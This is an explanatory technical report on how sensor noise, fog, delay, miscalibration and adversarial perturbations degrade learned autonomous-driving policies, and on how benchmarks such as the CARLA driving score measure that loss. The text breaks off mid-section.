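# Robustness of learned driving policies to observation noise, and the effect of safety-aware representations

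## What a learned driving policy is and what it observes

A learned driving policy is a function, trained on data instead of hand-coded by engineers, that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into steering and acceleration. In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation of Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system over nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

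A driving policy observes the road only through its readings, so an error in them can cause a driving error. This raises three questions: how noise in the readings harms driving, how researchers can measure that harm, and whether training aimed at safety reduces it, particularly training that gives the policy a prediction of coming danger. The answers depend a good deal on what the policy reads, how it learned, and where it was tested.

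### Observations and actions

Researchers write a policy as π, a function from an observation to an action, or more often to a probability distribution over actions. The observation is the input the policy receives, while the state is the true arrangement of road, vehicles and people at that moment. An observation can omit part of the state, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, or misreport it, as when a distance reading is two metres too long.

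Automated vehicles conventionally use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, and the planner usually follows hand-written rules. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, points out that errors can compound from one module to the next. It defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan, low-level controls or both. "Fully differentiable" means that a training algorithm can trace a driving mistake back through the whole program and adjust every part of it. The idea dates from 1988, when a system named ALVINN used a simple neural network to turn camera and laser range finder data into a steering command. An end-to-end system can still have intermediate outputs, such as the positions of detected vehicles.

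Not every learned policy starts from raw data, however. Many read a short vector of numbers in which most of the work of perception is already complete. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained policies of this compact kind. Their observation contains:

- 120 distances to obstacles, in the manner of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), with a range of 50 metres
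- 12 readings of the edge of the drivable area, with the same range
- the vehicle's own steering angle, heading, velocity and distance from its reference path
- 10 waypoints along the planned route, in coordinates centred on the vehicle

The observation contains roughly 150 numbers. The sensor inputs range from 0 to 1. If the scaling is linear, a distance reading of 0.2 means an obstacle is ten metres away. The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for acceleration and one for steering, which the simulator converts to physical commands.

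Policies that read camera images or lidar point clouds receive a much larger input. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a driving benchmark, has a standard sensor set of six cameras of 900 by 1,600 pixels, a lidar that returns 600,000 points per second, and five radars. Each set of camera images contains more than eight million pixels, and the dataset includes ten sets per second of driving. A network with this input has to find the vehicles and the lane edges before it can steer by them. Tesla's system appears to be a policy of this kind. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) quotes the company describing version 15 as an "end-to-end driving network", though the nine crashes involved earlier versions.

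The size of a policy's input affects what a noise experiment tests. A researcher who adds a random error to each of 120 distances is imitating, in simplified form, the mistakes of a perception system that the experiment leaves out. Fog in front of a camera changes millions of pixels together, and the policy's own perception layers have to process the result. Good performance in one of these tests is weak evidence of good performance in the other.

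Policies also differ in what they output. Some, such as Keswani and Bhattacharyya's, issue controls directly. Others output a planned path as a series of waypoints, which a separate controller converts to steering and acceleration. According to Chen and colleagues, predicting controls step by step can produce discontinuous manoeuvres and ties the network to the dynamics of one vehicle. Predicting a path avoids both problems but requires the additional controller. The survey found no clear gap in performance between the two approaches.

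### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to match an expert's driving. Its simplest and most common version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of a situation s and the expert's action a. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(π(s), a), which measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human drove through a simulated street using a physical steering wheel and pedals, keeping below 60 km/h and trying to avoid collisions but ignoring traffic lights and stop signs. A policy cloned from such data will also ignore red lights, because it has no examples of stopping for them. A more fundamental weakness is that behaviour cloning treats each recorded situation as an independent sample, whereas in real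 driving each action helps to determine the next situation. A small mistake takes the vehicle into a situation the expert never encountered, and because the policy has no examples for it, the next mistake tends to be larger. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters is called covariate shift. One remedy is to let the partly trained policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and add them to the training data with the expert's action for each.

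Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. This takes far more data than imitation does. It also requires an environment where the policy can act unsafely, because the algorithm learns that a manoeuvre is bad from the score that follows it. Each agent in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's study trained for 3.84 million simulated steps, which took 12 to 20 hours on a shared graphics processor. The early steps of such training would not be allowed on a public road. In the August 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues report that almost all papers on reinforcement learning for driving had stayed in simulation. The exception they cite is a real car that learned to follow its lane on an empty street.

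Researchers disagree about whether imitation or reinforcement learning produces the more robust policy. Keswani and Bhattacharyya summarise earlier work as showing that imitation needs little data but struggles in situations its examples don't cover, and that reinforcement learning finds more robust policies. Robustness here mostly concerns unfamiliar traffic, and a policy that handles an unusual merge very well might still swerve when a distance reading flickers. As of 2024, Chen and colleagues had found no report of end-to-end reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation. They suspected that the reward signal is too weak to train the deep networks that camera perception requires. Several groups have combined the methods, for instance by pre-training a network on demonstrations and then refining it with rewards.

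Driving policies trained by reinforcement learning have relied heavily on compact inputs, while many camera-based policies have been trained by imitation. A comparison of how well the two groups tolerate noise can therefore end up measuring the effect of input format instead.

### Reward, cost and the constraint between them

The usual mathematical frame for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

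J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the expectation runs over the drives that the policy produces.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function C(s, a), which counts undesirable events, and a threshold κ. Expected cost J_C(π) has the same form as expected reward, with C in place of R, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ κ

Safe reinforcement learning, in the sense that matters here, is training that tries to solve this second problem.

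In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's driving task, the reward at each step is the distance in metres the vehicle has advanced along its route, minus penalties for pointing away from the route's direction and for lateral distance from the lane's centre. The lateral penalty stops growing at two metres. Reaching the destination adds 10, and ending the episode in any other way subtracts 5. The cost is 2 for a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian and 2 for leaving the drivable area. If the car advances one metre in a step while 0.3 metres off centre, with a heading penalty of 0.1, the reward is 0.6 and the cost is zero. If it also scrapes another vehicle during that step, the distance, heading and lateral terms still total 0.6, but the cost is 2.

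If the designer simply subtracted 2 from the reward for each collision, two or three metres of extra progress would offset one. Keeping violations separate from the reward, with their own threshold, prevents this, but only on average. With κ at 1 and no discounting, a policy that has one collision in every second drive, and no other violation, still satisfies the constraint.

On 1,000 held-out traffic scenes, a policy trained with CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) earned a mean reward of 76.30 at a mean cost of 2.00, and reached its destination in 88% of scenes. TRPO-PID, which uses a feedback controller to adjust the weight on cost during training, produced a policy with a lower mean cost of 1.15, but its mean reward was only 51.88 and it reached the destination in 67% of scenes. Researchers call such behaviour conservative, and it is the standard complaint about safe reinforcement learning.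 For comparison, replays of the recorded human drives had a mean reward of 106.67 and a mean cost of 0.16. One response to this trade-off between reward and cost is to give the policy more information about danger. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) does this with a "steps-to-cost" network that predicts how soon the next violation will come.

In a Markov decision process, the policy receives the true state s, but a driving policy on a real vehicle receives only an observation. The task above uses the observation vector in place of s. Noise moves the observation further from the true state without changing the rest of the problem. Reward and cost still depend on the true state, so a collision incurs a cost of 2 whether or not the other car appeared in the distance readings.

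### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, a researcher feeds recorded sensor data to the policy and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The outputs don't control the vehicle, so if the policy steers slightly too far left, this counts as a small error and the next frame still comes from the human's correct position. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive the vehicle, usually a simulated one, and so change the next observation. The same steering error now puts the car slightly too far left, and the policy must correct this or drift further.

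Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Jia and colleagues ran both on several camera-based models. Their open-loop measure was the average distance between predicted and recorded positions over two seconds. Their closed-loop measure was the share of 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long, that the vehicle completed in time and without a traffic violation. UniAD-Base had the lowest open-loop error, 0.73 metres, and succeeded on 9.54% of the routes. DriveAdapter had an error of 1.01 metres and succeeded on 30.71%, though it was also trained using the internal features of an expert model, so the figures do not isolate what made it better. Jia and colleagues conclude that open-loop error can show whether a network has learned anything at all but fails for finer comparisons. The recordings are part of the problem. In nuScenes, a popular dataset for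 open-loop tests, about 75% of the validation frames only require the car to keep going straight, and a model that receives little beyond its own position and speed can score nearly as well as one with a full set of sensors.

The closed loop matters even more in work on noise, because all the harm from a bad reading may occur in the seconds that follow.

Closed-loop tests need a simulated world, and two simulators and two datasets come up repeatedly. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source urban simulator with configurable sensors and weather. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates scenes procedurally or replays real traffic data (*MetaDrive*, 2021). They sampled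 training scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of real traffic recordings, and these scenes average 85 vehicles and 130 metres of track. They also took scenes in Boston from nuPlan, a dataset and planning benchmark. The Boston scenes have fewer vehicles (52 on average) and shorter tracks (90 metres) but nearly twice as many pedestrians.

Replaying recorded traffic does not necessarily give a policy realistic sensor input. Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed both datasets in MetaDrive with background traffic that reacts to the vehicle, but their policies received only the 120 lidar-like distances and no camera image. Jia and colleagues similarly criticize nuPlan's own closed-loop test for representing other road users as bounding boxes and leaving out sensor simulation. Their benchmark runs in CARLA, which simulates a full set of cameras and other sensors, but with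 synthetic streets and weather. Running a noise experiment in CARLA instead of on replayed traffic therefore provides more detailed sensors but less realistic scenes.

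## Kinds of observation error and how they reach the controls

Researchers use the word "noise" for several kinds of error that behave quite differently, so a noise experiment in any simulator has to specify which kind it tests.

### Types of error

Engineers often classify sensor errors by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus "synergistic" faults in which several causes interact, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture. The safety standard that applies depends largely on the cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a lidar with a worn photodetector. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough for conditions such as fog.

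A driving policy receives only the altered readings, so two causes that alter them in the same way have the same effect on its driving. The errors fall into six types, based on how they change the reading. Here xₜ is the reading a perfect sensor would give at time step t.

| Error | What the policy receives at step t | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | xₜ plus a random error | A new error at every step |
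| Sensor corruption | A structured distortion of xₜ, as from fog or a dirty lens | Lasts as long as its cause |
| Sensor loss | Nothing, zeros, or the last good frame | From a single frame to the rest of the drive |
| Delay | xₜ₋ₖ, a correct reading from k steps earlier | Constant or in bursts |
| Miscalibration | xₜ with a fixed offset, shift or rotation | Nearly constant, sometimes drifting |
| Adversarial perturbation | The permitted reading that harms the policy most | Depends on the situation at each step |

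Random noise is the easiest observation error to simulate. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added errors drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) to their lidar readings, with the standard deviation σ setting the typical size of the error. They tested only this kind of error and acknowledge that more realistic corruptions still need testing.

Sensor corruption affects many readings together and in a pattern. Mud on a lidar's window blocks the same part of the view in every frame, while a lidar on another car can add false points that come and go. In the fault-injection software that Possenti and colleagues published with their classification, a crack or a deposit keeps its shape for the whole fault, while a transient disturbance takes a new shape in every frame. The software's severity levels do not come from measurements of damaged sensors, so researchers can use them to compare amounts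 of corruption but not to estimate how often a real car would encounter each amount.

*MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with 16 types of corruption, includes sensor losses such as crashed cameras, randomly dropped frames and missing lidar echoes, and also combines camera and lidar failures. The effect of sensor loss depends heavily on what the software substitutes for the missing data. In the software of Possenti and colleagues, a camera that fails silently repeats its last good frame, whereas a failed lidar delivers an empty point cloud. The empty point cloud can look like an open road, while the repeated frame looks normal but gets older at every step, so the loss amounts to a growing delay.

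Ordinary delays in the same software last one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera or lidar that records ten frames per second. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 1.5 to 12 metres in that time.

Miscalibration is usually small but persistent. *M3CAD* (2025), a benchmark for vehicles that share what they perceive, models it with random rotations of 0.1 to 0.2 degrees and shifts of one or two centimetres. A rotation of 0.2 degrees displaces an object 50 metres away by about 17 centimetres. In the benchmark's test, calibration errors of this size raised the planner's error to only 0.39 metres. Larger misalignments are more concerning, and Possenti and colleagues regard gradual drift as particularly insidious because the system keeps running while its sensor readings slowly become inconsistent with each other.

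The term "adversarial" describes how someone selects an error, not its physical origin, so an adversary could use any of the other types. In *STA* (2026), for example, the adversary can make a limited number of attacks. In each one, it replaces a current reading with the oldest one in a short memory, without altering the content of any reading. The policy's camera and numerical inputs are then no longer synchronized.

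### The perturbation set

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised the problem by adding an adversary ν to the Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy a perturbed state ν(s), and the policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The next state is drawn from p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state, so the perturbation affects it only through the action. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position and hits a wall.

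An adversary without limits could show the policy anything. The definition therefore includes a perturbation set B(s), which contains every state the adversary may show when the truth is s. One common choice lets each number in the observation change by at most ε, the perturbation size:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

The aim is then to find the policy with the best result against its own worst adversary:

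max over π, min over ν, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where aₜ comes from π(· | ν(sₜ)) and ν(sₜ) lies in B(sₜ)

Most attacks on observations use a bounded set of this general type, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022).

Random noise fits an older framework, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that such probabilities cannot describe an adversary that picks the worst case. The two frameworks also measure error size differently, so a policy that withstands 0.1 in one may not withstand 0.1 in the other. With ε at 0.1, no distance in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's lidar vector can be wrong by more than 5 metres, assuming linear scaling. Gaussian noise with σ at 0.1 has a typical error of 5 metres and no maximum.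 ε would need to be roughly 0.4, or 20 metres per beam, for B(s) to contain about 99% of the noisy vectors.

An adversary also changes which policies are good. In an ordinary Markov decision process, for every policy that acts at random there is a deterministic one at least as good. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which this is false. The adversary always shows the wrong state, so the policy that would be optimal with correct observations earns nothing, while a policy that picks its actions at random earns something because it ignores the observation. They also proved that some problems with an adversary have no policy that is best in every state.

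Their analysis assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state. A delayed reading depends on an earlier state, so the analysis covers delay only if "state" is defined to include recent history.

### Hidden pedestrians and unfamiliar roads

Suppose fog removes every lidar return from a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and the software records a missing return as maximum range. The observation is then identical to that of an empty road, and no processing of that observation alone can tell the two apart. If fog had instead changed the measured distance from 20 metres to 22, the pedestrian would still be in the data and further readings could reduce the error. When the returns are missing entirely, the policy needs another source of information, such as radar or a memory of earlier frames, or it has to drive as though someone might be there.

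Small perturbation sets leave this case out. The pedestrian's reading has changed by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a proof that a policy is safe for every perturbation up to 0.1 would not cover it. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is a different case, because the sensor has measured the van correctly and the observation is incomplete but not wrong.

An unfamiliar road layout is a different problem from observation error, because the policy can fail even with perfect observations. Xu and colleagues likewise separate uncertainty about observations from changes in the environment. To tell which problem caused a failure, one can give the policy the correct observation and see whether it still fails.

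Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, came close to running this check. Their CARLA benchmark pairs ordinary routes with altered versions that have the same location and traffic. One tested model, PlanT 2.0, receives true object positions from the simulator instead of sensor data. On routes where trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the entire road, its score (which combines driving quality and success rate) was 69.5% lower than on the paired ordinary routes. Sensor error cannot explain the drop, since the model had no sensors. In one case, TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a lidar, correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed.

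Their wall across the road is harder to classify. In four out of five versions it carries a full-size picture of a road, which the camera records accurately but some policies took for the real road. The picture could be called an attack on the observation, but it cannot explain the whole failure, because the scores of all the models in the detailed analysis fell from around 100 to zero, including that of PlanT 2.0, which receives no images. Much of the failure is probably due to the unfamiliar situation.

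### Phantom obstacles and fog

In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's lidar vector, random noise that seems modest can change what a road looks like. The figures in the next three paragraphs are calculations, not test results, and assume linear scaling and independent errors on each beam.

With 120 beams, a range of 50 metres and σ at 0.1, the typical error is 5 metres per beam. If the road is clear in every direction, each beam should read 50 metres, but about 19 will read at least 5 metres short, and the lowest will fall about 13 metres short on average. The observation then contains a phantom obstacle at about 37 metres, which appears somewhere else at the next time step.

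A policy might learn to ignore a single short reading, but this would be risky because a real car might also shorten just one beam. If the beams fan out evenly over a full circle, they are 3 degrees apart. At a distance of 37 metres, that is a gap of 1.9 metres, about the width of a car seen from behind.

Most of the phantom obstacles will be beside or behind the vehicle, where they matter less. Each forward beam reads 13 metres short only about once in 200 steps.

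Keswani and Bhattacharyya motivate their test with rain and fog, among other conditions, but fog has a different effect on lidar. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, derived it from the optics. In uniform fog, a fraction exp(−αR) of a light pulse survives a journey of R metres, where α is larger in thicker fog. A lidar pulse has to travel to the object and back, so the fraction becomes exp(−2αR). The fog also reflects some light itself, which adds a second term to the received power P:

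P_fog = exp(−2αR₀) · P_clear + P_backscatter

Here R₀ is the distance to the solid object. A common rule, which Possenti and colleagues also use, sets visibility at 3.912/α. At a visibility of 100 metres, α is about 0.039. An object at 10 metres then returns 46% of the power it would return in clear air, and an object at 50 metres returns 2%.

If the backscatter is stronger than what remains of the object's own reflection, the sensor reports the fog's distance instead. Hahner and colleagues show an example of thick fog masking an object 30 metres away. They also found that false returns cluster where nothing solid is nearby. On a road with a hill on the left and open space on the right, the false points appeared only on the right. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) adopts the same model and calls a return that the fog has moved closer a "phantom point".

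Full optical simulation is too slow for a moving car. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, who assembled 72 camera and lidar perturbations for tests that included a real vehicle, replaced it with a random rule. A return from distance d survives with probability

exp(−αd)

and the software adds false returns close to the sensor. In this rule α is a severity setting, so its values do not correspond directly to those in the optical formula. At 0.04 per metre, a return from 10 metres survives 67% of the time and one from 50 metres 14% of the time. An object that reflects 40 points at 50 metres keeps about five of them, and a detector may still find it. In a vector of 120 distances, where the same object might occupy a single beam, it would usually disappear.

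Gaussian noise on the distance readings has the same typical size at every range and creates false obstacles in all directions. Fog mostly removes distant objects from the readings, and the false obstacles it creates appear near the car. A policy could easily be good at ignoring isolated short readings but bad at slowing down when distant readings vanish.

### Policy sensitivity

How much an error in the reading changes the steering or acceleration depends on policy sensitivity, which is how much a policy's action changes when its observation changes slightly. For a policy that outputs a single action, one can measure sensitivity as the change in the action divided by the change in the observation. Sensitivity varies with the situation and with the direction of the error. A reading that is slightly too short may change nothing on a rear-facing beam but could cause hard braking on a forward-facing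 one.

The pattern of the error can matter more than its size. Suppose a simple policy computes the steering angle as a weighted sum of 120 readings, with all the weights equal in magnitude w. Independent random errors of typical size σ partly cancel, shifting the angle by about 11wσ. An adversary that can change each reading by at most σ can choose the signs of the errors so that they all turn the wheel the same way, shifting the angle by 120wσ. For small errors, a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum.

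For policies that output a probability distribution over actions, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that links sensitivity to lost performance. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s with correct observations, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the worst adversary. Then, for every s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ c · D

where D is the largest distance between the policy's action distribution for a true state and its distribution for any perturbed state in the corresponding set. The distance used is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The constant c equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in a single step.

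This bound supports making policies less sensitive during training, but it is a weak numerical guarantee. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, c is about 19,800 times the largest single reward. Discounted totals can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is tighter than that limit only when D is below about 0.01, and few driving policies are likely to be that steady.

A policy with low sensitivity can still be unsafe. One that holds the wheel straight whatever it observes has zero sensitivity, so noise doesn't affect it, but it also won't steer around a pedestrian. A useful policy has to respond strongly to real obstacles and weakly to errors that resemble them, and a single average of how much its actions vary doesn't show whether it does both.

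### Feedback, correlation and delay

In a closed loop, the policy's response to a bad reading affects its later readings, and this feedback can reduce the error or make it worse.

Suppose a lane-keeping car corrects one tenth of its apparent distance from the lane's centre at every step. If each reading of that distance has a fresh random error of typical size 0.5 metres, the car wanders by only about 0.11 metres in the long run, because each correction is small and the random errors partly cancel out. If the readings instead have a constant error of 0.5 metres, the car settles half a metre off centre, because the measured distance there is zero.

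Averaging over time has the same limitation. Averaging ten independent readings, each with a typical error of 5 metres, reduces the typical error to 1.6 metres, but it leaves a constant offset of 5 metres unchanged. Real errors often fall between these two cases. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, averaging ten readings only reduces a typical error of 5 metres to about 4.3 metres. Averaging also takes time. At ten readings per second, a car at 15 m/s travels 13.5 metres between the first reading and the tenth, and software has to correct for this movement.

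Experiments that redraw the noise for every frame may therefore make a policy look more robust than it is. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of an AI driving model that reasons in language, lists as a limitation that it perturbed each frame independently, whereas real sensor degradation is correlated in time. The study was also open-loop, so it could not detect cascading errors.

Braking shows how much a persistent error can matter. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If it starts to brake for an obstacle 5 metres too late, it has only 13.75 metres left and hits the obstacle at √(225 − 165), or about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Braking 5 metres early would only inconvenience the driver behind. Several of the errors described above can make a car brake 5 metres late. A lidar might overstate every distance by 5 metres, its data might be a third of a second old,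 or fog might hide the obstacle until it is less than 14 metres away.

Independent noise tends to have the opposite effect. Suppose a car takes ten distance readings per second, with a typical error of 5 metres, and brakes as soon as any single reading falls below 18.75 metres. At least one reading will probably be too short, so the car brakes too early in about 70% of approaches. It brakes at least 4.5 metres late in fewer than 2%. Tests with fresh noise at every step will tend to reveal unnecessary braking, and may miss the collisions that a constant offset would cause.

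The harm from a delay depends on how far the vehicle travels during it. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a simulated model car stayed on its route even with camera images 300 milliseconds old. At its speed of 0.15 m/s, it travelled less than 5 centimetres in that time. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 metres. *DrivingBench* (2026) tested language models as drivers of a real Toyota Corolla. With a model named Astra in control, the car moved a median of about 4 metres between the last image the model received and the acceptance of its next motion command.

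Performance can also drop sharply as delay increases. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), at least 91% of runs completed their routes with an added delay of up to 100 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, no more than 9% did, and at least 83% ended in collisions.

The lane-keeping example suggests a reason. A car that corrects 30% of its apparent offset at each step remains stable when its readings are four steps old. When they are five steps old, it corrects for a position it has already left, and each overshoot takes it further from the centre than the last.

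The threshold depends on the policy and the task. *SWIFT* (2026) ran a similar test on the Bench2Drive routes, and its model kept about two thirds of its driving score when the delay rose from 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a one-second delay, it completed fewer than 1% of its runs successfully. The test delayed the commands and also made the policy decide less often, so old observations account for only part of the decline.

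Errors can be correlated across sensors as well as over time. A car can combine cameras, lidar and radar so that one compensates for another, and this works reasonably well when low sun blinds the camera but not the radar. Possenti and colleagues argue that it can fail when data arrives late or the sensors are misaligned. Each sensor then appears to be working normally, and the method that combines them has no obvious basis for discounting any one of them.

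### Compounding error in imitation-trained policies

Feedback is especially dangerous for policies trained by imitation. An observation error can push the car off the expert's path and into situations unlike those in the training data (covariate shift), where the policy is likely to make further mistakes. Researchers call this buildup of mistakes compounding error.

Suppose a policy has a probability of 0.001 of making a mistake at each of 200 steps. If it always recovers immediately, the expected number of bad steps is 0.2. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the expected number is about 19. As long as mistakes are rare, this second number grows roughly with the square of the drive's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, for problems with a finite number of states, this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner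 can ask the expert what to do during a drive. Collecting expert corrections for the policy's own mistakes may still help in practice, but it carries no general guarantee.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, and the theoretical results for continuous actions are worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some seemingly harmless problems, an imitation policy's error when it runs can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with H. As an illustration, a deviation of 1 centimetre that grows by 5% per step reaches 1.3 metres after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) acknowledges that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent this in general, and studies two other changes: having the policy commit to several actions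 at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore more widely.

These are worst-case results about mistakes that come from imperfect learning, so they do not predict how a particular car will behave when its sensors are noisy. But noise also pushes the car away from the expert's path at every step, and a policy that cannot recover from its own mistakes has no obvious way to recover from these deviations. Reinforcement learning offers some protection because the policy spends much of its training in positions that its own errors led to. However, a policy trained only on clean readings has practised returning to the lane only with accurate information about where the lane is.

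## How the loss of driving performance is measured

Researchers measure how much noise harms a policy's driving by scoring it with clean observations and again with noisy ones. The result can depend on which score they use, because some scores improve when a car gets stuck or crashes early.

### Path error and collision rate

Path error, the usual open-loop score, is the average distance in metres between planned positions p̂ₜ and recorded positions pₜ over T time steps:

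path error = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

The formula weights errors in all directions equally. A plan that lags one metre behind the human driver in the same lane has the same error as one that runs one metre to the side, possibly into oncoming traffic.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares path error with closed-loop scores for seven published models. If path error predicted the scores perfectly, their rank correlation would be −1. The paper reports −0.36, which is not statistically significant, and the values in its own table give only about −0.14. An open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which combines collisions, lane departures, progress and comfort, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Even so, the planner with the best collision record ranked third in the open loop but fifth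 in the closed loop, where it lost points for driving slowly.

Collision rate means different things in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, other road users follow a recording and cannot react, and the collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit one of them. In a closed-loop test, it is the number of actual collisions per route or per kilometre.

Both open-loop scores have a problem with missing outputs. Some driving models generate their plan as text, which is not always a valid path. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, point out that the usual calculation leaves such frames out, so a model can fail completely on the hardest frames without affecting its average. To correct for this, they divide the error on corrupted data by the error on clean data, then multiply by one plus the share of invalid outputs. If a model's error rises by 20%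 and a tenth of its outputs are invalid, the result is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The correction is lenient, because a model that produced no path in half the frames would only have its ratio multiplied by 1.5.

### Driving score

Most closed-loop tests in CARLA use some version of the driving score from the simulator's public leaderboard. The driving score for a route is R × P, with a maximum of 100. Route completion R is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers, and the infraction score P starts at 1 and falls with every violation.

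In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each violation multiplies P by a fixed factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route scores 60 with one vehicle collision and 36 with two.

Multiplication creates an incentive to stop. Suppose a car has hit one vehicle by the halfway point and will hit two more if it continues. Stopping gives it 50 × 0.6 = 30 points, whereas finishing gives it 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6. If collisions come at a steady rate, the score peaks after about two of them and falls from then on. Leaderboard entrants noticed this and began to end their runs early on purpose, as CARLA acknowledged when it announced a new formula for March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as

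P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of violations of type j and cⱼ is its weight, for example 1.0 for a pedestrian and 0.70 for a vehicle. The same car now scores 29.4 if it stops and 32.3 if it finishes. The incentive has not gone away entirely. A car with a clean record after 90% of the route keeps 90 points if it stops there, but finishing with one vehicle collision would leave it with 59.

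Bench2Drive still multiplies penalties together. Three runs that each complete 90% of a route, with zero, one and two red-light violations, score 90, 63 and 44.1. Jia and colleagues knew that this makes scores erratic, which is one reason they chose short routes with a single traffic scenario each, where violations have less chance to accumulate.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat slow driving. One protocol for the Bench2Drive routes multiplies the driving score by a penalty for it, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. According to Wang and colleagues, Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second. If noise mainly makes a policy drive more slowly, the measured loss will depend on the protocol.

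Averages hide some of the differences between routes. If one car finishes its route with an infraction score of 0.5 and another completes only half its route but commits no infractions, both have a driving score of 50. A reader who sees only the average completion (75%) and the average infraction score (0.75) would multiply them and get 56 instead of the correct average of 50. Publishing the results for each route is safer.

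### Reward, cost and episodes that end early

Reinforcement learning studies usually report mean reward and mean cost per episode, but what counts as a cost varies widely. Keswani and Bhattacharyya count collisions and departures from the drivable area. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses MetaDrive, but its cost is the number of time steps in which the car exceeds 10 km/h. A collision ends the episode but adds nothing to the cost, so the two studies' cost figures measure different things.

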